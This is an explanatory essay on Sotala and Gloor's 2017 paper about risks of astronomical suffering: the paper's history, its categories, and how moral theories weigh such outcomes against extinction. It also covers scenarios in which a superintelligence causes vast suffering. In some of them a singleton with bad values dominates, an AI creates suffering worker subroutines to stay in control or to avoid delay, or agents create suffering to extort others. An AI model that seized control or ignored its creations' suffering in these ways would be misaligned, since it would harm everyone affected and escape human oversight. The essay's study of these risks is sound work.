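# Sotala and Gloor's "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering"

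## The paper and how the idea of a suffering risk reached academic journals

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) is a paper by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of a future with severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Sotala and Gloor argue that these risks are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability, and that a very powerful AI could either cause or prevent them. The paper appeared in volume 41, number 4 of *Informatica*, pages 389 to 400, a computer science journal that the Slovene Society Informatika publishes.

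Both authors worked at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk. It was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German-speaking organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good. Its staff gave special priority to preventing extreme suffering. Sotala had studied computer science in Helsinki and worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. In an interview about the paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), he told Lucas Perry that the Berlin institute contacted him after noticing his writings. Gloor had already argued in several of the institute's reports for putting the prevention of suffering first. In the Informatica paper, the two address readers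 who do not share that view.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a system far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. His term "existential risk" refers to a risk that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Sotala and Gloor object that many writers use the term as if it meant extinction alone, because the second half of the definition can include futures in which humanity survives and most lives are miserable.

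AI alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Much of the concern behind it is that an AI indifferent to people might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some unrelated goal. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be a singleton, but Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely way for one to arise soon. Nobody could overrule such an agency, so its goals would largely determine whether vast suffering occurred. This is why they call superintelligence a possible "cause or cure" in their title.

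The paper came first in a special issue of Informatica on superintelligence. Ryan Carey, Matthijs Maas, Nell Watson and Roman Yampolskiy edited the issue, and their *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017) credits Sotala and Gloor with outlining "a new category" of risk. The journal received the manuscript on 31 August 2017, the last day for submissions, and its contents page for *Vol. 41 No. 4 (2017)* gives 29 December as the publication date. According to the masthead of the *Special Issue* (2017), a paper needs the approval of at least two referees from outside the author's country, and Sotala and Gloor thank two anonymous reviewers.

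The paper went through proper peer review, but the editors had invited position papers and "visionary" papers and had promised to judge them on the quality of their arguments. The referees were therefore assessing an argument, and the paper contains no numerical estimate of how probable an s-risk is. The field was also small, and Yampolskiy, one of the four editors, had written a survey of AI risk with Sotala two years earlier.

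### Earlier versions of the idea

The institute was already familiar with the category when it reached journals. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, a web essay first published in 2011 and revised until 2019, Brian Tomasik asked whether spreading into space would increase or reduce suffering. He put the chance of an increase at about 70 percent, counting only suffering, not happiness. His main reason was that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured far more could run far more minds. Unless suffering were extremely rare among those minds, the total would rise. He thought the additional suffering might come from wild animals on newly settled planets, from simulations detailed enough to contain conscious creatures, and from programs inside large AI systems that work in ways resembling pain.

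Tomasik also considered the reply that humans are kinder than the aliens who might otherwise colonise the same region. Suppose colonisation under human values causes half a unit of suffering and colonisation by aliens causes one. If human values were sure to prevail, humans should colonise whenever the chance of alien colonisation exceeds one half. But Tomasik gave a probability of one half that a rogue AI or evolutionary competition would displace human values, which would cause a full unit of suffering. The expected harm of human colonisation is then 0.75, so for it to be justified, the chance of aliens arriving later would have to exceed 75 percent, which he found hard to believe. He stipulated these numbers and remained unsure of the answer. He recommended bargaining with supporters of space colonisation over safeguards, and thought that fighting them would achieve little.

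Bostrom had come close to the idea in a chart that classified risks by scope and severity. One person's death is personal in scope and terminal in severity, while the death of all humans is global and terminal. A 2013 version of the chart included a further grade of severity, "hellish", but gave no concrete outcome for it. Sotala and Gloor took this omission to imply that he still regarded extinction as the worst case. Their own chart gives prolonged torture followed by death as the hellish outcome at the personal level and a "global hellscape" at the global level.

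The institute's staff developed the AI side in 2016. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), a report from June of that year, listed what would have to go right for AI to produce a utopia: the right people would have to build it, describe good values satisfactorily, find a way to program them in, and perhaps solve some problems in decision theory. Since all of this together seemed unlikely, Gloor proposed studying how failures differ and steering away from the worst.

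The Informatica paper's most direct predecessor was *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, an essay by Gloor and David Althaus that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in September 2016. They complained that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering. To separate the two, they imagined an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future already containing 10^35 happy ones. This event would be an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, because it would leave humanity's potential almost entirely intact.

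Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. The tickets are worth buying only if the future will contain more happiness for each unit of suffering than a person thinks it takes to make up for that suffering. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness should want the tickets only if the future will contain more than 100 for each unit of suffering. Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term" for suffering risks. In *S-risks*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, their colleague Max Daniel (2017) presented the concept to newcomers as the institute's main focus. He referred them to Althaus and Gloor's essay for the fuller argument.

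The name, the contrast with extinction and a stock of scenarios all existed before Sotala and Gloor submitted their paper. They added a typology of suffering outcomes, a survey of how various moral theories would rank them, and much supporting literature from psychology and history. According to a footnote, section 5, on suffering that a superintelligence might cause, reprints material from Gloor's 2016 report. The paragraph on fallback goals for AI in section 6 is nearly identical to one in that report, with "backup" changed to "fallback".

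Sotala and Gloor dropped one of the report's more surprising arguments. Gloor had suggested, crediting Carl Shulman, that an AI with modest goals could be worse than one with boundless goals. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible will turn nearly everything into paperclips, which cannot suffer. But if its only goal is to protect a single paperclip, it will have almost all its resources left for research, simulations and defence, which might involve suffering minds.

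Sotala and Gloor cite Gloor's 2016 report and two pieces by Tomasik, and they thank Althaus and Daniel for comments. They do not cite Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, the essay by Althaus and Gloor, or Daniel's talk. They introduce the term with "We term" and give no source for it, so a reader who came to the subject through Informatica would not have learned where it came from. This may explain why the guest editors called the category new.

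### Three conditions for working on a risk

Sotala and Gloor organise the paper around a test for whether a risk is worth working on. The outcome must be severe enough and have a reasonable probability, and there must be some way to reduce its probability or severity. In the interview, Perry gave three examples, each of which fails one condition. Nobody can do anything about the eventual death of the universe. A stranger's threat to simulate 10^40 suffering minds unless paid a million dollars would be terrible if carried out, but it is too improbable to act on. Losing a hair next week is very likely but too minor to matter.

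The paper's discussion of severity starts from published estimates of how large the future could be. Bostrom had suggested that a single star might support 10^25 minds, and other researchers had suggested that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. Even one in a billion of the minds around one star would be 10^16 minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. These figures show that the stakes could be enormous, but not that such minds will exist or suffer.

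The test is easy to accept, partly because Sotala and Gloor attach no thresholds to it. They then conclude that work on s-risks is of comparable importance to work on extinction, a stronger claim that passing the test does not establish. Two risks can both pass even if a year of research would achieve far more on one than on the other. The benefit depends on the severity of the outcome multiplied by its probability and by the share of the danger that the work removes, so the comparison with extinction has to take all three into account. If suffering outcomes were ten times as bad as extinction, a hundredth as likely and equally preventable, the same work would do a tenth as much good.

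In 2016, Althaus and Gloor had also considered neglectedness, on the grounds that the first people to work on a problem few others study should find the easiest gains. Sotala and Gloor did not include it in their 2017 test, although they remarked that research on s-risks was scarce. Sotala told Perry that basically no one outside the institute seemed to be looking at them. This neglect strengthens the case for an additional researcher in 2017 without making the risks themselves larger.

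### Who has cited the paper

Other academics took up the subject fairly soon. Émile Torres discussed suffering risks from space colonisation in the journal Futures in 2018. Sander Beckers, a philosopher at Utrecht University, cited Sotala and Gloor's paper in a book chapter and included their institute in a list of centres concerned with the dangers of AI. He cited the paper as one of several works on harm that might come to an AI, as opposed to harm that an AI might do. The citation did not concern the paper's main subjects, the scale of the suffering and the comparison with extinction.

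In June 2019 Steven Umbrello and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner published an article in the journal Philosophies with "suffering risks" in its title. They wrote about embodied AI, systems whose intelligence depends on having a body, and about a form of suffering that might occur in cognition without consciousness. If suffering does not require consciousness, many more systems could be capable of it. Umbrello has also warned that computers built from biological material could make such risks more likely. This work goes beyond Sotala and Gloor, who mention worker robots only briefly and treat the requirements for consciousness and suffering as a major open question.

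More recent writers have tended to rely on the web essays. Grey and Segerie (2025) cover s-risks in an optional note in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey intended as a textbook chapter. They define s-risks as involving suffering that could vastly exceed all suffering in human history, which is close to the Informatica wording. Their examples include digital workers and simulations of evolution, which Sotala and Gloor had also discussed. But the sources they cite in the note are Althaus and Gloor's essay and two later introductions by Tobias Baumann and Anthony DiGiovanni. The institute's own staff likewise used the 2016 essay for the definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's updated introduction to s-risks.

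Similar wording is weak evidence of influence here, because people at one small institute wrote most of the early material. For example, the community encyclopedia entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* and the paper use almost the same phrase about exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor also edited their essay as late as August 2019, so its present text doesn't reliably show who wrote which phrase first. The edited essay does refer readers to the Informatica paper for an overview of the ways vast suffering could come about.

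*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), which is about international competition over AI, cites Gloor's web essay "Altruists" in a footnote, beside the 2023 public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. The passage is about whether to take experts' warnings of extinction seriously, so even this citation has little to do with suffering.

These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the paper did less to spread the idea than the essays around it. It gave academic authors a refereed source, and at least Beckers used it as one. The definition has mostly spread through Althaus and Gloor's essay, which is shorter and which the institute kept up to date. Usage figures do not show which did more to spread the idea. PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy, lists 723 downloads of Sotala and Gloor's paper, 110 of them in the latest six months of its count,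 so people were still downloading it some years after publication.

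## Three kinds of suffering outcome and how they compare with extinction

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Their first condition requires only that such an outcome be bad enough to deserve attention, but they also argue that many moral views would consider some of these outcomes at least as bad as human extinction.

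Most earlier writers on AI risk treated a worthless future as the worst case. This could be literal extinction or what Sotala and Gloor call "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but the AI in charge pursues goals that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Both futures have a value of zero, but Sotala and Gloor argue that a future can have negative value.

### Fates worse than death

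Sotala and Gloor start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. They report that in a 2016 survey by Emily Rubin and colleagues, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients considered being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube and being confined to bed worse than death.

The survey is slightly weaker evidence than this. Rubin's team asked 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to rate each condition on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Rubin's own summary, *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by CHIBE, a health economics centre at the university, combines patients who rated a condition worse than death with those who rated it equal to death. For incontinence, the combined group was slightly more than half of patients, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Most of the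 patients were not living with the conditions they rated, and Rubin warned that people may adapt to conditions they expected to find intolerable. *Adaptation and illness severity* reviews evidence that patients typically value their own state of health more highly than healthy people imagining it do.

Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that the patients were making predictions, so they also point to voluntary euthanasia, which several countries allow and some people have chosen. They take this as confirmation that some lives are worse than death, at least in the judgement of the people who choose to die. In *Does context matter?*, a more recent survey of the public, respondents rated 15.5 percent of health states as worse than death in Australia, 12.2 percent in the UK and 5.3 percent in Ireland. These shares at least doubled when the researchers asked people to imagine having three months to live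 with limited support. People disagree about which states are worse than death, but the argument depends only on some states being worse.

The patient analogy is harder to apply to a civilisation. A patient weighs the good and bad in their own life, but in a civilisation the happy people and the miserable people are different people, and nobody experiences the balance between them. The analogy works well for a future in which everyone is in agony, since each person might prefer death. For a mixed future, it also needs a rule for adding up different people's lives, and moral theories differ on what that rule should be.

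### Defining the three outcomes

Sotala and Gloor use a very simple rule to introduce their categories. A predominantly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. If the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones, the total is negative, and it would have been better if nobody had existed. They then distinguish three outcomes:

- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, part of the population at some moment suffers so terribly that the total dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history.
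- In a **net suffering outcome**, at some point in time, more people have lives filled predominantly with suffering than have lives filled predominantly with happiness.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, the same is true when counting all the people who will ever live.

A single future can fit more than one of these descriptions. A net suffering outcome might be temporary, with happy people outnumbering unhappy ones in the long run. In the pan-generational version, things never improve enough to make up for the bad period.

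Only the astronomical outcome has to be large. To estimate how many minds one star could support, Bostrom assumed that a structure around it could perform 10^42 computing operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10^17, so the star could support about 10^25 minds. If one in 10^10 of them suffered terribly, 10^15 minds would be suffering. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans have ever been born, so 10^15 is roughly 8,500 times as many.

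The amount of suffering also depends on how long it lasts. If the humans born so far lived for 25 years on average, they have lived for about three trillion years in total, and 10^15 minds would together live that many years in about a day. Even if every human had suffered constantly, 10^15 suffering minds, a tiny fraction of the minds around one star, would soon have suffered for more years in total.

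The definition covers all suffering on Earth, including that of animals, which changes the comparison. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. At the 2020 rate, killing 10^15 animals would take about 14,000 years. Wild animals add far more to the total because they have existed for so long. If only ten billion suffering vertebrates had been alive at each moment over the past 500 million years, they would have suffered for 5 × 10^18 years in total, and the 10^15 minds would need 5,000 years to match them. If insects can suffer, including them could raise the historical total enormously.

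So a civilisation around a single star might or might not qualify, depending on which animals can suffer and how much. For a civilisation spread over millions of galaxies, animals on one planet would make little difference. The assumption that future minds will run on computers matters more. Bostrom also gave a conservative figure of about 10^10 biological humans per star, and one in 10^10 of those is a single person.

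### Testing the categories

Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. This is an astronomical suffering outcome if the unhappy ones suffer severely. It is nowhere near a net suffering outcome, because only one being in ten billion is unhappy.

At the other extreme, suppose a catastrophe leaves ten survivors, six of them miserable. This is a net suffering outcome. It is also a pan-generational one if the ten have no descendants and we count only from the catastrophe onwards. But ten people cannot suffer more than all previous life on Earth, so this is not an s-risk. A net suffering outcome is an s-risk only when the population is also enormous.

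The simple scale causes a more serious problem. Suppose sixty people have mildly unhappy lives, worth −1 each, and forty have wonderful lives, worth +10 each. By head count this is a net suffering outcome, but the total is 400 − 60, or +340. Classical utilitarians, who judge an outcome by its total happiness minus its total suffering, would be glad these people existed. If nobody else ever lived, this would also be a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Yet Sotala and Gloor write that classical utilitarianism would treat such outcomes "as something to avoid under all circumstances", which is true only if every happy life is exactly as good as every unhappy life is bad.

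Counting people can also miss terrible futures. If sixty people have a welfare of +1 and forty have −10, most people are happy but total welfare is −340. A classical utilitarian would prefer an empty world, yet this one isn't a net suffering outcome. Defining the net outcomes by total welfare would fix this problem, but it would require comparing the intensity of different people's happiness and suffering. Sotala and Gloor do describe their scale as simplified.

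Ordinary people's judgements fit neither method very well. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans online what share of a thousand people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76 percent. Participants may have given suffering extra weight, or they may just have considered torture more intense than falling in love.

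In a second experiment, the researchers therefore specified the intensity of people's happiness and unhappiness on a scale from −100 to +100. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy people at −1, a classical utilitarian would need only about 1 percent of the population to be happy. Participants wanted 62 percent on average, so most of them would probably have rejected the world with sixty mildly unhappy people and forty very happy ones. When the happy people were at +1 and the unhappy people at −100, a classical utilitarian would need 99 percent to be happy, but participants accepted 82 percent, which made them more willing than a utilitarian to accept extreme suffering. They seem to have paid more attention to how many people were happy or unhappy than to how intensely they felt.

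### Who would trade one risk for the other

Nearly every moral view gives some reason to prevent vast suffering, but the views differ on whether to do so when it would make extinction more likely. A measure might have probability *a* of turning a terrible future into an empty one and probability *b* of doing the same to a good future. If the terrible future is worth −*S*, the good one *V* and the empty one 0, the measure is worthwhile when *aS* is greater than *bV*.

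For a classical utilitarian, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 equally intense miserable lives are bad. If these are the two possible futures, *S* equals *V*, and the measure is worthwhile only if it is more likely to prevent the terrible future than the good one. A person who gives suffering 100 times the weight would accept the measure even if it were 99 times more likely to prevent the good future. In practice, a classical utilitarian who expects the future to go well will usually put survival first and accept even astronomical suffering if happiness outweighs it. Gloor later guessed, very roughly, that a person would have to weigh extreme suffering about 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness to make preventing suffering the higher priority.

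Other aggregative theories also add up value across people, but they may count satisfied preferences, flourishing or achievement as well as happiness. Sotala and Gloor point out that minds in agony probably have few of these goods either. These theories would imply much the same trade-offs as classical utilitarianism unless they gave extra weight to suffering.

Under a rights-based theory, an s-risk might be objectionable because people, and perhaps animals, have a right not to suffer needlessly, or because a mind that can't escape its suffering has lost its autonomy. Sotala and Gloor don't explain how to weigh an s-risk against extinction under such a theory. The answer would probably depend on how the suffering was prevented, since many defenders of rights would refuse to kill living people to spare future ones, however many there were. They might also think that suffering nobody causes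 violates no rights.

Sotala and Gloor then describe four intuitions that lead toward suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

Prioritarians hold that the same improvement to someone's life matters more the worse off that person is. Across the universe, this view favours preventing the worst lives, especially if technology allows minds to suffer more than any human brain can. But most prioritarians can still count good lives as valuable, so they would have to give the worst off a very large extra weight before preventing the worst lives matters more than an astronomical number of good ones.

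Another intuition is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Someone who holds it would rather help a million people in pain than bring ten million happy people into existence. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, but the loss of future happy generations would count for little. Comparing extinction with a future that contains suffering would then mean weighing the lives of present people against the suffering of future ones.

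This view is difficult to state consistently. If creating a person is neutral whether their life would be fairly good or wonderful, the two outcomes seem equally good, even though the wonderful life is clearly better for that person. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge the difficulty and note that David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid it, but only by holding that a new life is at best neutral, and bad if it contains any suffering or frustrated preference. The intuition also seems less common than one might suppose, since the participants Caviola and colleagues questioned thought it good to create happy people as well as bad to create unhappy ones.

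A more demanding view is that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Karl Popper denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical, and according to *Compassionate Principlism*, an article on medical ethics, Derek Parfit defended the claim that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain. On this view, the 10^25 victims in Althaus and Gloor's example could make the future worse than an empty one, despite the 10^35 happy beings. But a single victim could also make it worse than an empty one, so it is hard to explain why only astronomical suffering should count against survival.

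The evidence on how many people share this intuition is mixed. In a pilot study described by Caviola and colleagues, 14 people were asked whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and 13 said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their minds. Yet the average participant in the falling-in-love experiment accepted a world in which almost a quarter of people felt as if they were being tortured. The button study was very small, and participants were asked what they themselves would do. Many people might refuse to cause pain for others' benefit and still be glad that a world containing both exists.

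The last intuition is that happiness is just the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor trace it to Epicureanism and Buddhism, and quote Gloor's account of pleasure as a temporary escape from hunger, boredom, worry and similar discomforts. A person absorbed in a task or meditating peacefully may feel no intense pleasure, but has nothing to escape from. On this view, creating more pleasure is useful only if it relieves suffering, and an empty universe lacks nothing of value. Anyone who holds it would therefore accept almost any increase in the risk of a painless extinction to lower s-risk.

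### How far the survey of moral views goes

Sotala and Gloor acknowledge in a footnote that they present no intuitions on the other side, because they only want to show that many people would consider s-risks important. That aim is reasonable, but a comparison with extinction needs both sides. Some people think no amount of avoided suffering could make up for the end of all art, knowledge and love. DiGiovanni notes that on classical utilitarianism and some related views, securing wonderful lives can take priority over preventing unlikely suffering.

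The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public is closer to Sotala and Gloor's side, relying partly on the experiments by Caviola and colleagues. DiGiovanni summarises a related idea, that people think each additional miserable life is as bad as the one before, but each additional happy life matters less than the last. If so, suffering becomes relatively more important as populations grow. This would matter in a future with 10^35 people, but participants in the experiments considered a world of only a thousand, and their answers about it were not very sensitive to how intense the suffering was.

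People who are unsure which moral view is right might give s-risks some priority because almost every view condemns severe suffering, but they disagree about what makes a future good. The usual reply is that these people should prevent extinction first, so that humanity survives to work out the answer. DiGiovanni objects that humanity might not get the chance, because in many futures with vast suffering, AI systems will have taken control or settlers will have spread too far apart to coordinate. Survival therefore preserves the option of choosing well only if people with decent values remain in charge.

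Sotala and Gloor suggest avoiding the conflict. People with different values could agree to support measures that reduce extinction risk without increasing s-risk, reduce s-risk without increasing extinction risk, or reduce both. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor thought that greater global stability would plausibly reduce both. They thought disaster shelters might help humanity survive, but that the survivors could rebuild a civilisation with worse values and more dangerous arms races. Sotala and Gloor's proposal is sensible, but people with different values would still disagree about how to divide money between measures that help with only one of the risks.

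### How the definition changed

Althaus and Gloor's essay now defines s-risks as risks of events that would bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. They count only suffering that people can influence. Because the comparison is no longer with Earth's past, an event that would cause more suffering than has occurred on Earth does not necessarily qualify.

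In 2023, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. Under the older definition, some s-risks could be poor priorities even for people who care most about suffering, which might suggest that s-risks in general are unimportant. The older definition also seemed to cover a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally have headaches. Calling this an s-risk sounded like a call to prevent the utopia, which many readers had found off-putting. The Informatica definition is less open to this complaint because it requires severe suffering, but it would still cover a mostly wonderful galaxy in which one person in a billion is in agony.

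The revised definition has the odd consequence that whether an event counts as an s-risk depends on how much suffering one already expects. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future with 10^35 miserable beings. That chance adds 10^33 miserable beings to the expected total. An event that adds 10^25 is a hundred-millionth as large, so it might not qualify as an s-risk, even though Althaus and Gloor still use it as their example of one. Someone who expects much less suffering overall could count the same event as an s-risk. The old definition at least used a fixed point of comparison, the suffering in Earth's history, even if nobody knows how much that is.

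Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, uses another threshold, suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, and explains that factory farming does not meet it. He also divides s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal, as when farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because it is cheap. Agential s-risks come from agents who want to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as that of wild animals on many planets.

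His categories divide outcomes by cause, while Sotala and Gloor's divide them by how many suffer and how that number compares with the number of happy people. The suffering of wild animals on a billion planets would be natural if they had evolved there and incidental if humans had introduced them, though they would suffer just as much either way. The cause makes no difference to whether the outcome is worse than extinction, but it matters a great deal for preventing it. Settlers could decide not to take wildlife with them, but to help animals that were already there, someone would have to reach them.

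## How a superintelligence could prevent or cause such suffering, and how likely it is

Sotala and Gloor next argue for their second condition, that vast suffering has a reasonable probability of occurring. They begin with suffering that could arise in a civilisation nobody controls and that a superintelligence with good values could prevent. They then turn to suffering that a superintelligence could cause.

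### Suffering that a superintelligence could prevent

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to colonise space on a massive scale could probably also make its members' lives worth living, and that we could therefore assume it would. People also want the future to go well, and almost nobody wants it to go badly for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor reply that people often fail to use technology for the good it could do. When they wrote, 795 million people were hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Advances in seafaring had allowed slave traders to ship nearly 12 million Africans into slavery, and factory farming had led to huge numbers of animals being maltreated.

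They also report a more hopeful view from Ben West, who wrote in 2017 that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency would end factory farming, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. On this view, whether future digital workers suffer depends on whether the cheapest way to get work done involves suffering, which nobody knows. DiGiovanni suggests that digital workers are unlikely to suffer if it is very easy to design minds that work without suffering. If it takes effort, some of the people or AI systems in charge may not bother.

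Competition could push a society into a state that none of its members want. Bostrom imagines an economy run by uploads, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. If anxious or unhappy uploads got more work done, they could displace happy ones. He compares their lives to running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor happiness. The question can't be settled yet, because it depends on how mood affects the productivity of minds that don't exist. But if unhappy uploads did prove more productive, an employer who insisted on happy ones might go out of business.

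Sotala and Gloor add that undirected change tends to make things worse, because a good outcome needs many things to go right and a single failure can ruin it. Bad events also affect people more than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from divorce, widowhood or disability, while the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely.

Against this, Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. They point out that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, which tracks material prosperity. Suffering may have more to do with negative feelings, which depend more on respect, autonomy and having people to rely on. They leave a proper review of the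 research to others.

The argument from undirected change has a larger gap. Random changes to a good world would probably destroy what is valuable in it, but they could leave the world empty rather than full of suffering, since most arrangements of matter contain no minds. Sotala and Gloor stress this difference between a future with no value and one with negative value. Findings about human psychology also may not apply to artificial minds, because designers could choose how strongly those minds react to bad events.

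New technology could also let cruel people harm far more victims. Sotala and Gloor think active sadism is relatively rare today, but that may offer limited protection. According to DiGiovanni, sadism tends to occur with traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, so people who want to cause suffering may be unusually eager for power and good at manipulating others.

Carl Shulman's argument, which Sotala and Gloor discuss, gives a reason to expect happiness to predominate. A civilisation might devote some of its resources to computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Suppose 1 percent of resources produces 1 unit of feeling in ordinary minds and 1,000 units in these computers. If 1 percent of resources goes to maximum pleasure and 0.1 percent to maximum suffering, the computers produce 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. Even if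 every ordinary mind is miserable, the remaining 98.9 percent of resources adds only 98.9 units of suffering. Happiness would then exceed suffering by about five to one because slightly benevolent people controlled a small share of the resources.

This assumes that pleasure and suffering take equal resources to produce. It also doesn't rule out astronomical suffering, since the example still contains almost 200 units of it. As Sotala and Gloor note, the possibility of such efficient suffering makes astronomical suffering more likely, because someone might create it to extort those who care. A singleton without compassion could also prevent anyone from creating the offsetting pleasure.

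But a singleton with good values could stop all of these developments. It could forbid cruel uses of technology and enforce rules that competitors would never keep voluntarily. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Sotala and Gloor cite, gives the example of every country halving its military and spending the savings on infrastructure. Nearly everyone would be better off, but no country has an incentive to act, so it would take a power above all countries to order the change.

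But this argument shows only that a superintelligent singleton would be able to prevent suffering. Several AIs might compete just as people do, and a single AI might have bad values.

### Suffering subroutines

A suffering subroutine is a subordinate process or agent that can suffer while doing its job inside a larger AI system. The AI in charge need not aim to cause or prevent suffering. It might create large numbers of worker robots and software agents to build factories or settle other planets.

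Sotala and Gloor suggest that these workers might feel pain because pain is useful. It guides behaviour in many kinds of animals, and its evolution suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. Humans also evolved empathy, partly because they had to cooperate, but a superintelligence with no equals would not have that reason to care about its workers.

A superintelligence's workers might even have negative feelings and almost no positive ones. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson theorized that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and relationships. An AI that wanted to stay in control might have little use for workers who developed independently.

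The argument from evolution is suggestive at best. Evolution could only modify existing animals step by step, while an engineer can start afresh, so the easiest solution for one may not be the easiest for the other. Sotala and Gloor say only that a superintelligence might use pain if it were the most efficient option. They describe three ways in which an AI could come to accept this:

- **Anthropocentrism:** its designers make it care only about humans or sufficiently human-like minds, so it ignores the suffering of its workers.
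- **Indifference:** its designers fail to give it human values, and it places no intrinsic value on avoiding suffering.
- **Uncooperativeness:** it pursues something like classical utilitarianism and makes no concessions to people with other values.

The last case is surprising because a classical utilitarian dislikes suffering. But Bostrom estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for every second that space colonisation is delayed, so spending a year on developing painless robots would mean losing about 3 × 10^21. An AI that followed its designers' instructions exactly and took this estimate literally might send out suffering robots immediately, even though it would have preferred painless ones if they had been ready.

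### How simple a suffering mind can be

The danger from subroutines depends heavily on what suffering requires. The simpler a process can be and still suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create huge numbers of suffering processes by accident. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's chapter *Suffering* (2016) for the view that suffering has narrow requirements. The chapter offers what he calls a first, rudimentary concept of suffering.

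In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger gives four conditions that any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must be in a state that it wants to end. It must also be unable to distance itself from that state by recognising it as a representation that its own mind has produced. Someone having an ordinary nightmare meets this last condition, but a lucid dreamer does not, because they know they are dreaming. Metzinger does not claim that meeting all four conditions guarantees suffering.

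If he is right, a simple program that sorts numbers is safe, and engineers could make more complex systems safe by removing one of the conditions. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, consider the drawbacks of doing this. If consciousness makes machines more useful, companies that leave it out will lose to companies that don't. A system without a self-model or preferences would probably work badly, and one that constantly noticed how its own experiences were produced would waste effort. Agarwal and Edelman propose instead training a conscious machine not to identify with its self-model, much as some Buddhist meditators try to do, though this is a hypothesis about machines nobody has built. They also cite simulations in which alternating good and bad states motivated agents better than good states alone. *On the ethics of constructing conscious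 AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether anything could perform the function of suffering without actual suffering.

Tomasik sets the bar much lower. In *What are suffering subroutines*, on the website Reducing Suffering, he sees no sharp boundary between humans and simpler processes, only differences in complexity. He thinks even a program that an operating system shuts down early has its goal frustrated, though he believes this matters extremely little. In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he suggests that automated stock trading might be at least somewhat conscious. He is very unsure whether enormous numbers of simple processes would carry much moral weight or hardly any.

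It is also unclear how to count their suffering. Tomasik imagines 20 programs writing to the same part of a disk, one after another. Each overwrites the previous one's data, so 19 of them seem to have had their wishes frustrated. But if each only wanted some data to be on the disk, all 20 got what they wanted.

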